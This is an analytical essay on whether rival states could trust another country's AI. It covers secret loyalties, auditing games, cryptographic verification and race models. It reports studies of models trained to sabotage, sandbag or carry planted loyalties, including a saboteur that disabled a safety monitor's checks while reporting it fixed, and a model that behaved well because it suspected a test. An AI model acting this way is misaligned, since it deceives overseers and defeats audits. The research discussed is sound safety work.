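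Anthropic's restrictions applied to the American military but not China's, so an American general could object that his side was giving something up for nothing. States sometimes accept a limit that also binds their rivals when they would never accept it alone, but the Pentagon had no such option in this dispute. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that a state will not let a company restrain it, and much weaker evidence about restraints that two states adopt together.

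The dispute also gave other countries a reason to be wary of American AI, even if its answers are fair. A foreign ministry that relied on Claude because it believed what Anthropic had written about even-handedness would have seen the US defence secretary propose in February 2026 to compel the company to hand over its technology, and then try to cut it off from much of its business. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its opinions, but it does not stop a later government from trying to compel the company. The ministry would therefore have to trust the US government as well as Anthropic. Even the Pentagon, a paying customer in Anthropic's own country, argued that it could not be sure what the company might do to Claude.

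## Whether rivals could check whom an AI serves

If the Pentagon could not be sure what an American company might do to Claude, a foreign government would find it even harder to be sure, because it has no contract to cancel and no power to question the company's engineers.

Suppose North builds an AI that is impartially aligned, and says so. South values a race at 40, like the government in the earlier example. North's AI is worth 60 to South if the claim is true, and 0 if the AI secretly works for North. South should accept the AI only if it thinks the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true. North's claim barely affects that estimate, because a lying government would say the same thing. The political scientist James Fearon explained in a similar way why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have. Each state has reason to misstate what it knows about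 itself, and neither can bind itself to keep a promise once it has grown stronger.

### What South would have to check

North can publish its AI's alignment target, so South could begin by having its lawyers check it for anything that favours North. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance might deal with a loyalty that a developer states openly in such a document. But the document records only what the developer intended. Even Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on the American public's principles, had no direct measure of whether the model followed them.

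South would also want to see the training data, the rules for scoring answers, and a record showing that nothing else went into the model. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Dave Banerjee calls this preserving the model's integrity, meaning that nobody can make secret or unauthorised changes to its weights, its training data or the machines that train it. North's leaders might sincerely believe that their AI is impartial and be wrong because somebody has tampered with it. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AIs among the possible culprits. An insider who gets caught faces prosecution, but a state risks only damaged diplomatic relations and perhaps sanctions, which might not deter a government that expects to lose a race.

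Inspectors could question the finished AI and put it through simulated crises. But South mainly wants to know how the AI would behave in a war between the two countries, which is difficult to simulate convincingly.

South would then need to know that North was using the model South had inspected. A computer can reduce a file of weights to a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Inspectors could record this code and compare it later with one taken from the machines North was using for the work. But a model with the same weights can behave differently under new standing instructions, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found when they told chatbots to be neutral. North might also run another model elsewhere, which South could hope to find only by monitoring chips and data centres.

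### Loyalties that nobody declares

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize a country. It starts from the danger Shulman described, that whoever commands an army of obedient AIs needs no one else's consent. An AI openly loyal to one politician would alarm everyone else, so a plotter might prefer a hidden loyalty. In one example, military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them.

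*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says the beneficiary could also be a state, a company or a single executive. An AI with a narrow loyalty might take one specific action in response to one specific signal, while an AI with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the beneficiary in every conversation and choose for itself how to do so.

An AI can also act as if it were loyal to someone without anyone having intended it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A foreign government could not easily have checked that explanation.

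Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn about exclusive access, in which a few people have sole use of the most capable AI for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public or breaking into computers. This danger doesn't require a hidden loyalty, because the AI could obey the people using it. Auditing the version sold to the public would not reveal a more capable version, or one that refused less, inside the company or a ministry. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several parties.

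Parliaments, opposition parties and armies therefore have reasons of their own to check whom an AI serves. A company's chief executive could plant a loyalty to himself in a system that his own government uses, and the government might then vouch for that system to a foreign rival in good faith. Governments that fear this have a reason to pay for better audits even if they don't care about reassuring anyone abroad. But a government that checks its AIs for loyalty to an executive might still accept loyalty to itself, the kind that worries its rivals most.

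Banerjee thinks hidden loyalties should be easier to defend against than AIs that develop bad aims by accident. There are only so many people or institutions a plotter would want an AI to serve, and investigators have to catch a loyalty to each of them only once. Different companies' AIs are also unlikely to share a loyalty, so comparing them could expose it. The short list would help South, which already knows whom it suspects. Comparing different companies' AIs would help less, because a government might have planted the same loyalty in every AI its country produces.

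### Teams that searched for a planted objective

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and another team tries to find it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model's objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

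Anthropic got an even better result with models that had not been trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An AI auditing tool ran about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor, who does the same job on the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results and correctly identified which models were saboteurs and which were not. One saboteur had been told to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, but it disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the monitor was fixed.

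Working alone, the AI tool identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but they disappeared among thousands of others when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The saboteurs also behaved much more normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, so Treutlein and colleagues think they would be hard to distinguish from harmless models without realistic examples of the company's work. To audit a military AI this way, South would need realistic examples of North's military work.

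Auditors did much worse against opponents who were trying to beat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The auditors examined five models. Two hid their real ability on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A team of three or four people spent 160 hours of work reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring activity inside the models. They caught one of the two models that were hiding their ability, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

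The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Showing a model a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both underperformers, but it also improved some of the harmless models. The auditors still judged only two of the five correctly. We can't estimate how often audits fail in general from one team and so few models. But the false accusations are a serious problem for rivals, because a government that accuses another of cheating may end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

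Both games concerned sabotage or hidden ability. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) instead planted in their models a loyalty to a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would help him, but only if the users already held extreme views that favoured him. They did so in about 70 per cent of conversations with such users, and in at most about 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where they were not supposed to.

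The auditors could only talk to the models, using five kinds of questioning. They found nothing when they knew only that a hidden loyalty was possible, or when they also knew what circumstances would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name instead of the circumstances, the best method revealed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts, and many methods still revealed nothing. So knowing whom to suspect gives South a small advantage. Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could test every combination of beneficiary and circumstance, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 10 beneficiaries in 1,000 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would require 200,000 conversations.

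Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 examples from each of several datasets and rated how worrying they were. When one example in eight was planted, the monitor gave seven examples its highest rating, and five of those were planted. When only about one in 32 was planted, it gave three examples that rating, and one of those was planted. Finding even one planted example would give investigators a reason to look further, although Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this kind of monitoring. Their models were small by current standards, and they did not try methods that look inside a model.

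Sheshadri and colleagues compared many methods, including some that look inside the model. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58 per cent.

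Methods that examined the models' internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best ways of questioning the models. One method meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they did not have. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. For the hardest kind of model, the success rate averaged 22 per cent across all the tools, and no tool did much better than conversation. An inspector who does not know how a foreign laboratory hid something cannot tell whether the results from the easy or the hard cases apply.

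These rates suggest roughly how much an audit could reassure South. Suppose South initially sees a 50 per cent chance that North's AI is impartial, and an audit finds nothing wrong. If the audit detects hidden loyalties 35.5 per cent of the time and never flags an impartial AI, South's confidence rises to 61 per cent, below the two-thirds it needs. A detection rate of 58 per cent would raise it to 70 per cent, which is just enough. But if that audit also wrongly flags a fifth of impartial AIs, a pass is weaker evidence, and South's confidence rises only to 66 per cent, just short of the threshold.

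That calculation is generous because it counts any of ten guesses as a success, and a foreign ministry can't make ten accusations and hope that one is right. It may also be too harsh, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and stronger ones should do better. South would also have to repeat the work for every new version of the AI. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4 took a lot of skilled researchers' time.

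### When the AI can tell that it is a test

An audit is useful only if the AI behaves the same way afterwards. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that leading models can recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. In the Anthropic audit, for example, one of the saboteurs received an angry order to release another AI without permission. It considered whether the order was real or a test, reasoned that refusing would build trust if it was a test, and then refused, as a well-behaved AI would have.

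The auditor caught that model because the model wrote down its thoughts, including its hidden goal. Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and for now this gives inspectors some of their best evidence. But an AI may come to make such decisions without writing anything about them, and a malicious developer could train the behavior in directly, as the researchers did in the game about hidden ability, where the written reasoning was no help. Taylor and colleagues think it is probably too pessimistic to assume this of today's models, but they describe a growing awareness that current monitoring is fragile.

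Developers can respond by making the tests more realistic. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its auditing tool, Petri, with changes meant to make it harder for models to notice they are being tested, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Anthropic also has records of how its own staff use Claude and can imitate them, but a foreign inspector would lack such records. An inspection by a rival would probably be a formal event on an agreed date, with unfamiliar people asking about the subjects on which the two governments disagree.

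### What an inspection gives away

North would least like to show South the evidence that would help South most. Anyone who copies the AI's weights has the AI, so if North shared them to prove that it had not built a powerful weapon, South could retrain its copy to obey South and would then have such a weapon. South could also learn from the training data and methods how to build the next system, and realistic military examples would reveal North's plans.

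North could invite inspectors into its building and let nothing leave. But South would worry that North's computers were showing it answers from a different model, and North would worry that any equipment South brought was meant to steal the weights. A laboratory in a neutral country might help if both governments trusted it, though few countries have the necessary experts and North would still have to show the laboratory everything.

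Existing cryptographic methods offer a partial solution. They can prove that a computer ran a particular calculation on a particular file without revealing the file. Such a proof could show that North was using the model South had audited, although for large models, producing it currently takes far more computing power than the calculation itself. It would not show whether the model had a hidden loyalty, because a model can run exactly as its weights specify and still be disloyal.

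The leader in a race has the most to lose from an inspection, and the state that is behind has the most to gain from stealing. North can't easily tell whether South wants a thorough inspection because it is frightened or wants to catch up, and if North refuses, South can't tell whether it is protecting its lead or hiding something. North could end the argument, and its own exclusive access, by giving South a copy of the AI. But North would lose its lead, and either country could then change its own copy.

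### A jointly trusted judge

Rivals might get more from an AI that they trusted with one narrow job. Suppose North and South agree to limit how much computing power each uses to train AI. Their records would show whether they had complied, but would also reveal much about how each country builds its systems. The two governments could choose an AI together, let it read the records inside a sealed computer, and have it report only whether the limit was kept. They would then wipe the computer to erase what the AI had learned, which they couldn't do with a human inspector.

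This avoids much of the conflict over secrecy, because the judge need not be an advanced system. Both governments could start from a model whose weights are already public, and each could examine it for as long as it liked. They could also test it on thousands of invented records with known answers. If it made no mistakes on 3,000 of them, they could be fairly confident that it would misjudge fewer than one in 1,000 similar records.

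A hidden loyalty could still survive those tests. If it affected only one record in a million, 3,000 random tests would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. It would be safer to have each government supply its own judge and have people examine any case on which the judges disagreed. North could then escape a finding against it only by corrupting South's judge too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly recommends that governments buy AI from several companies and get their evaluation tools from independent sources.

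The judge could still reveal too much if the governments kept asking it questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million, so the governments would have to agree on the questions in advance. The judge would also know only what the records contained, and North could leave a secret data centre out of them. If it found a violation, South would still have to decide how to respond. Giving the AI power to impose penalties would again raise the question of whom it served, with much more at stake.

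A more ambitious plan would have the joint AI audit North's most powerful system and tell South only whether it passed. North could then give the joint AI access to the weights and training data without showing them to South. But an auditing AI working alone found one of Anthropic's three saboteurs, and the best-equipped investigator in *AuditBench* failed 42 per cent of the time. A more capable auditor would do better, but if it came from North's own laboratories, South would have to audit the auditor too. The joint AI could more realistically check computing records against an agreed limit, because an older model that both governments already have might be good enough for that.

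## What race models and a laboratory experiment predict if alignment succeeds

If South can check North's AI well enough to trust it, whether South stops building its own depends on how it weighs the harm of losing the race against the danger of racing. Game theorists' models of that choice can't forecast what a government will do, but they show which assumptions must hold for better alignment to calm a race. In several of the models, better alignment can intensify the race instead.

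### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

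When the teams know one another's capabilities, the second-placed team determines how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its safety level is its chance of getting a working AI, so overtaking is worth about s − d. If the follower holds back, it gets the leader's AI, which works with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is no better than holding back as long as s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

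With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. The risk falls to 50 per cent at an enmity of 0.4 and to zero at 0.2. The leader has the same lead and technology in all three cases, but it can take more care when enmity is lower because its rival is less averse to losing.

Averaging over leads of different sizes gives a similar result. If two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a disaster risk of 67 per cent at an enmity of 1 and 42 per cent at 0.5. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 83 per cent.

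Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. With two teams, this ignorance lowers the risk from 67 to 50 per cent at an enmity of 1, and from 42 per cent to zero at an enmity of 0.5. That complicates the case for inspections. If inspectors showed South that North's AI was impartial, enmity would fall, but if they also revealed how close the two countries were, the race could become more dangerous. An AI judge that both countries trusted, and that answered a single question and revealed nothing else, would avoid some of this danger.

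In this model, progress in alignment can only reduce the risk. If research halved the delay that precautions cause, a lead of 0.2 would count for as much as 0.4 does now, and the risk at an enmity of 1 would drop from 80 to 60 per cent. But the model assumes that every team builds an AI, while real states could decide not to, and better alignment might lead them to build one.

### What happens when a state can hold back

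In an example with invented numbers, a state values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and nobody building AI at 0.6. A rival's safe AI is again worth 1 − e, and if both states build, each has an even chance of winning.

At first enmity is 0.8 and alignment is poor. If one state builds alone, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both race, it is 70 per cent. Building alone is worth 0.5, and being left behind is worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. If both race and avoid disaster, each state is equally likely to get 1 or 0.2, an average of 0.6. Racing is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.

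Operator alignment cuts the two risks to 5 and 30 per cent but leaves enmity at 0.8, since each AI still serves its owner. Impartial alignment cuts the risks equally and also lowers enmity to 0. The table shows what a state gets in each case.

| | Nobody builds | Builds alone | Is left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Operator alignment | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
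| Impartial alignment | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Before alignment, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 0.60 by holding back too and 0.50 by building, so mutual restraint is stable. A race is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build gets 0.18 by joining in and only 0.10 by staying out. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

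Operator alignment ends this arrangement. Building alone is now worth 0.95, so each state wants to build if its rival holds back, and it still wants to build if its rival builds. Both race and end up with 0.42 instead of 0.60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and trusting the rival to hold back would not stop either state from building. Although every AI is safer than before, the risk of disaster rises from zero under restraint to 30 per cent.

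If the states had already been racing, the same research would have cut their risk from 70 to 30 per cent and more than doubled each state's expected payoff. So anyone who fears that operator alignment will make things worse has to believe that the states would not have raced without it.

Under impartial alignment, a state that is left behind gets a payoff of 0.95, and joining the race would reduce this to 0.70, so it has no reason to compete or to sabotage its rival's laboratories. But the states don't give up AI, because a world without it is worth only 0.60 to them. Instead, one builds it and the other lets it do so. Both might start building by accident, since each wants exactly one of them to build, but a conversation should be enough to settle which one goes ahead.

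Staying out of the race can be the better choice even if some enmity remains. Staying out is worth 0.95 × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity, and joining is worth 0.7 × (1 − e/2). The two are equal when e is about 0.42, and staying out is worth more when e is lower.

South can use the same threshold when it isn't sure that North's AI is impartial. South's enmity is 0 if North is telling the truth and still 0.8 if North is lying. Its average enmity falls below 0.42 once South thinks North's promise is at least 48 per cent likely to be true. That is less than the two-thirds South needed in the earlier example, partly because even a disloyal AI is worth a little to South here.

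Lower enmity does not restore the outcome in which neither state builds. A state deciding whether to build alone compares its chance of avoiding disaster with 0.60, its payoff if neither builds. Its rival's AI doesn't affect that comparison, so restraint fails once the lone builder's risk of disaster drops below 40 per cent, however friendly the two states are.

A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same conclusion with different payoffs. It sets the value of nobody building at 0 and compares the gain from winning with the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of 10 per cent is enough to make a mutual pause stable. The post replies to the claim that states would hold back only if they put the chance of doom well above 50 per cent. One commenter adds that a leader who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age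 may value winning much more, so it would take a greater risk to deter them.

### Safer technology and the temptation to use it

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the expected gain of the first state or company to deploy a powerful AI. If the winner takes everything, the expected gain is πV − (1 − π)D − I, where π is the probability that the AI is aligned, V is the AI's value, D is the loss from a catastrophe and I is the investment. With V = 100, D = 300 and I = 10, the leader expects to lose 30 at π = 0.7, so it waits. At π = 0.9 it expects to gain 50, so it deploys. If the second-placed side receives half of V, as it might from an impartial AI, the leader's expected gain at π = 0.9 falls to 5.

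Partial progress can be worse than none. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a cautious version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can make. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

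In one example, enmity is 0.3, and both states always deploy the powerful version if each deployment has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above 17 per cent the lagging state can wait, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Safety research that lowers the risk per deployment from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because the states respond by deploying the version they had been avoiding. Further improvements do reduce the total risk, since both states already deploy that version every time.

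Safety improvements are more likely to backfire in this way when enmity is low, because friendlier rivals exercise some caution that a safer version can lead them to abandon. Bitter rivals deploy even the dangerous version, so making it safer helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they can offer a large one. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk of disaster in their model.

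In the model, the rival a leader should worry about is a capable state that is somewhat behind and dreads losing, because it has a good chance of winning only if it gambles. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level with the leader can hope to win with the cautious version. A leader facing the dangerous kind of rival may rush too, to end the race before that rival causes an accident. Stafford and colleagues note that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. An impartial AI would do the most good by persuading a rival in Russia's position that it didn't need to gamble.

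States in this model can choose to wait for a fully safe technology if enmity between them is very low. In another example, the cautious version has a 1 per cent chance of disaster at each attempt. Two states that are level in the race do not try it if enmity multiplied by its chance of ending the race is 0.02 or less. If its chance of ending the race is 12 per cent, they wait as long as enmity is below about 0.17.

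The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models whether two states would pause work on superintelligence. It assumes that a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the prize, each state pauses whatever the other does, and if it is mild enough, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

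Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's argument depends on this fear, which successful alignment would remove. If the risk of catastrophe fell from 15 to 1.5 per cent, a catastrophe would have to be ten times as bad for the expected harm to stay the same.

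They also find that a pause becomes easier when winning brings less advantage over the loser. This seems to contradict the worked example, but a pause means something different in each case. In their model, somebody still wins after both states pause, only more safely, so a state that minds losing less has less reason to hurry. In the worked example, holding back means that nobody builds AI at all. Impartial alignment could therefore help slow a race without giving states any reason to do without AI.

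Rushing can even be the right choice for every team in a race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which teams that ignore safety develop faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If ignoring safety makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, they rush whenever the risk of disaster is below about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off going carefully. Below 33 per cent, they are better off rushing, so regulation is unnecessary in the model. But the model counts only the losses of the teams that took the risk, and bystanders would probably set the limit well below 33 per cent.

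### Alignment as a competitive advantage

Aschenbrenner's claim that alignment could be the key to beating China rests on a prediction about the public. He doubts that people would let anyone deploy an AI with, say, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and points out that no drug regulator would approve a medicine with such a risk. He expects the public reaction to powerful AI to be clumsy but intense, like the lockdowns of 2020. A developer with an ambiguous safety case would be blocked, but one whose solution convinced most experts could deploy its AI.

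This is a good argument for funding alignment research if the race is going to happen anyway. It also describes a restraint on the race that the research would remove. As long as nobody can show that a powerful AI is safe, public fear may hold back both sides, or at least the side whose government has to listen to its voters.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that there is a race worth winning. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes what people are doing from what would serve their interests, and argues that companies and states may be racing to build AI when going fast is bad for them even from a selfish point of view. She compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

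Grace and Aschenbrenner disagree less than they seem to. Her argument fits the first row of the table, where building AI alone is worth less to a state than mutual restraint. His fits the second, where a state knows that its AI will be beneficial and so has strong reason to race. If his research programme succeeded, it would weaken her case, unless every state received the benefits of the AI, whichever state built it.

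A common reply to Grace is that a state has to race if its rival is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. It takes no position on what a state should do if a rival were certain to race. It also cites evidence that there was no real race at the time: governments were investing modest sums, researchers were moving between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers had published their models' weights. Such evidence quickly goes out of date. The claim that one state's restraint encourages restraint in others matters most in a stag hunt, where each state wants to do what the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that learns its rival is holding back has an opportunity to win by racing.

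People who don't make Grace's mistake can also race against their common interest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms race once their number passes a critical level, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An agreement between two governments that trusted the same AI would not remove this pressure unless the governments also restrained their own companies.

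Alignment makes an AI race attractive, but the race may lead governments to undo the alignment. The essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* reports Yudkowsky's warning about AIs that are safe only because their developers constrained them. A government in an arms race might be tempted to remove the constraints if the AI would perform better without them.

### What people did in a simulated race

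In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race for money. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

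Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. After the race, the winner could lose everything to a "setback". The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Both preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played no more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gamble, did not predict how they played.

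The group with a maximum setback risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Comparing the groups is the closest the experiment comes to testing what happens when technical progress makes AI safer, and it suggests that people become a little more reckless. But the added recklessness was small compared with the gain in safety. A winner who played Unsafe as often as the average player would have faced a setback risk of about 51 per cent in the most dangerous version and about 6 per cent in the safest. The comparison is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers added the safest version later and its players included many more South Africans.

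The paper's title refers to a pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found when exploring the data afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third, a result that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). In an analysis that left out how players had started, the increase was about 27 per cent and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more inclined to choose it again. So the data don't firmly show that falling behind makes people reckless.

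The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it. That fits the claim in *Against racing to AGI* that one side's restraint encourages the other's, although Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they can't show one move caused the next.

None of this shows how people would react to an impartial AI. The winner took the whole prize in every version, so the experiment never varied how much it mattered who won. Researchers could vary this by giving the loser half of the prize, or nearly all of it, and seeing whether people slowed down. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would hurt the loser as well. Unlike national leaders, the players had only a few pounds at stake and no voters, generals or borders to consider.

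### When control itself has a value

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. Whether they could reduce it to zero depends on why states want their own AI. An impartial AI can cure a country's diseases and protect its cities even if another country built it, but it can't put every government in charge.

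Suppose, in the worked example, that a share k of the value a state gets from its own AI comes from controlling it. Then enmity cannot fall below k, however fair the rival's AI is. South can still do better by staying out of the race as long as k is below 0.42, so a government can care quite a lot about control and still let its rival build. But the more it values control, the surer it has to be that the rival's AI is impartial. South needs to be at least 64 per cent confident of this if k is 0.2, 77 per cent if k is 0.3, and 96 per cent if k is 0.4. In the earlier calculation, the best auditing tool raised South's confidence from 50 to 70 per cent at most, which would be enough if k were 0.2 but not if it were 0.3 or 0.4.

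North also gives up control if it builds an impartial AI. Suppose k is 0.3 for both states. If North openly builds an AI that obeys it, South joins the race and North gets 0.42. If North builds an impartial AI and South believes it is impartial, North gets 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. So even a selfish leader can have a reason to build an AI that serves everyone, because this keeps the rival state out of the race. But North would get 0.95 if it built an obedient AI that South mistook for an impartial one. If South joins the race whenever it discovers the deception, North does better by being honest only when it thinks the chance of discovery is more than about 54 per cent.

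Some governments may care mainly about how powerful they are compared with their rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures rivalry. Suppose an impartial AI adds 5 units of capability to each state. At ψ = 0.5, each gains 2.5 units of security. At ψ = 1, neither gains any, and above 1, both become less secure. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains, and no impartial AI could solve it by giving both states more. Nash's bargaining rule could give a larger share to the state that cares more about relative power, but its rival may care about relative power too.

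Taken literally, though, the formula implies that if ψ is 1 and the two states are equally capable, neither would fear an AI catastrophe that destroyed both. Each one's security would be zero before and after the disaster. Real leaders presumably want to survive, so the formula can describe only part of what they want.

Much then depends on whether states want power for its own sake or for protection. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* follows the political scientist John Mearsheimer in assuming that states seek relative power because they care more about security than prosperity. A state that wants power for security might accept an AI that reliably stopped either side from attacking the other, but a state that wants to rule its neighbours would not. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over two limits on things the Pentagon said it did not plan to do, which suggests that officials can value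 the right to decide even when they do not plan to use it.

The same essay notes that states do not always behave as Mearsheimer expects. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, the United States and Europe did not treat China simply as a rival for power. But the essay describes such periods as temporary. A government that stayed out of the race during one of them would still be relying on another country's AI long after the goodwill ended, and by then it might be too far behind to build its own.

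## Arguments for cooperating before alignment is solved

A government that expects goodwill to run out could try to settle terms with its rival now, before either has a decisive lead. It would have to do so without an AI that both sides trust, because nobody has built one. Even so, some writers argue that states should cooperate before alignment is solved, because solving it may take decades and a race could end in disaster long before then.

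### A ban that needs no shared values

Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to separate the question of whether to rush ahead with superintelligence from the question of what to do with one if somebody found a safe way to build it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they call the second question a trap, because debating it leads people to see superintelligence as a prize. In their view, a government that raced to build it would be pursuing a "suicide button" it had mistaken for a genie in a lamp. They would keep even their own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), out of negotiations about a ban.

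This makes agreement much easier, because North and South would not need a common position on religion, minority rights or who owns the strait. But they would still have to agree on the factual claim that nobody can control a superintelligence. Officials who trust their own engineers to control one will still see it as a prize, whatever the negotiators leave off the agenda. A ban also favors the state that is behind, because the leader gives up its lead.

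### What a halt would require

Researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using the AI they already have.

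The draft bans developers from using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that amount.

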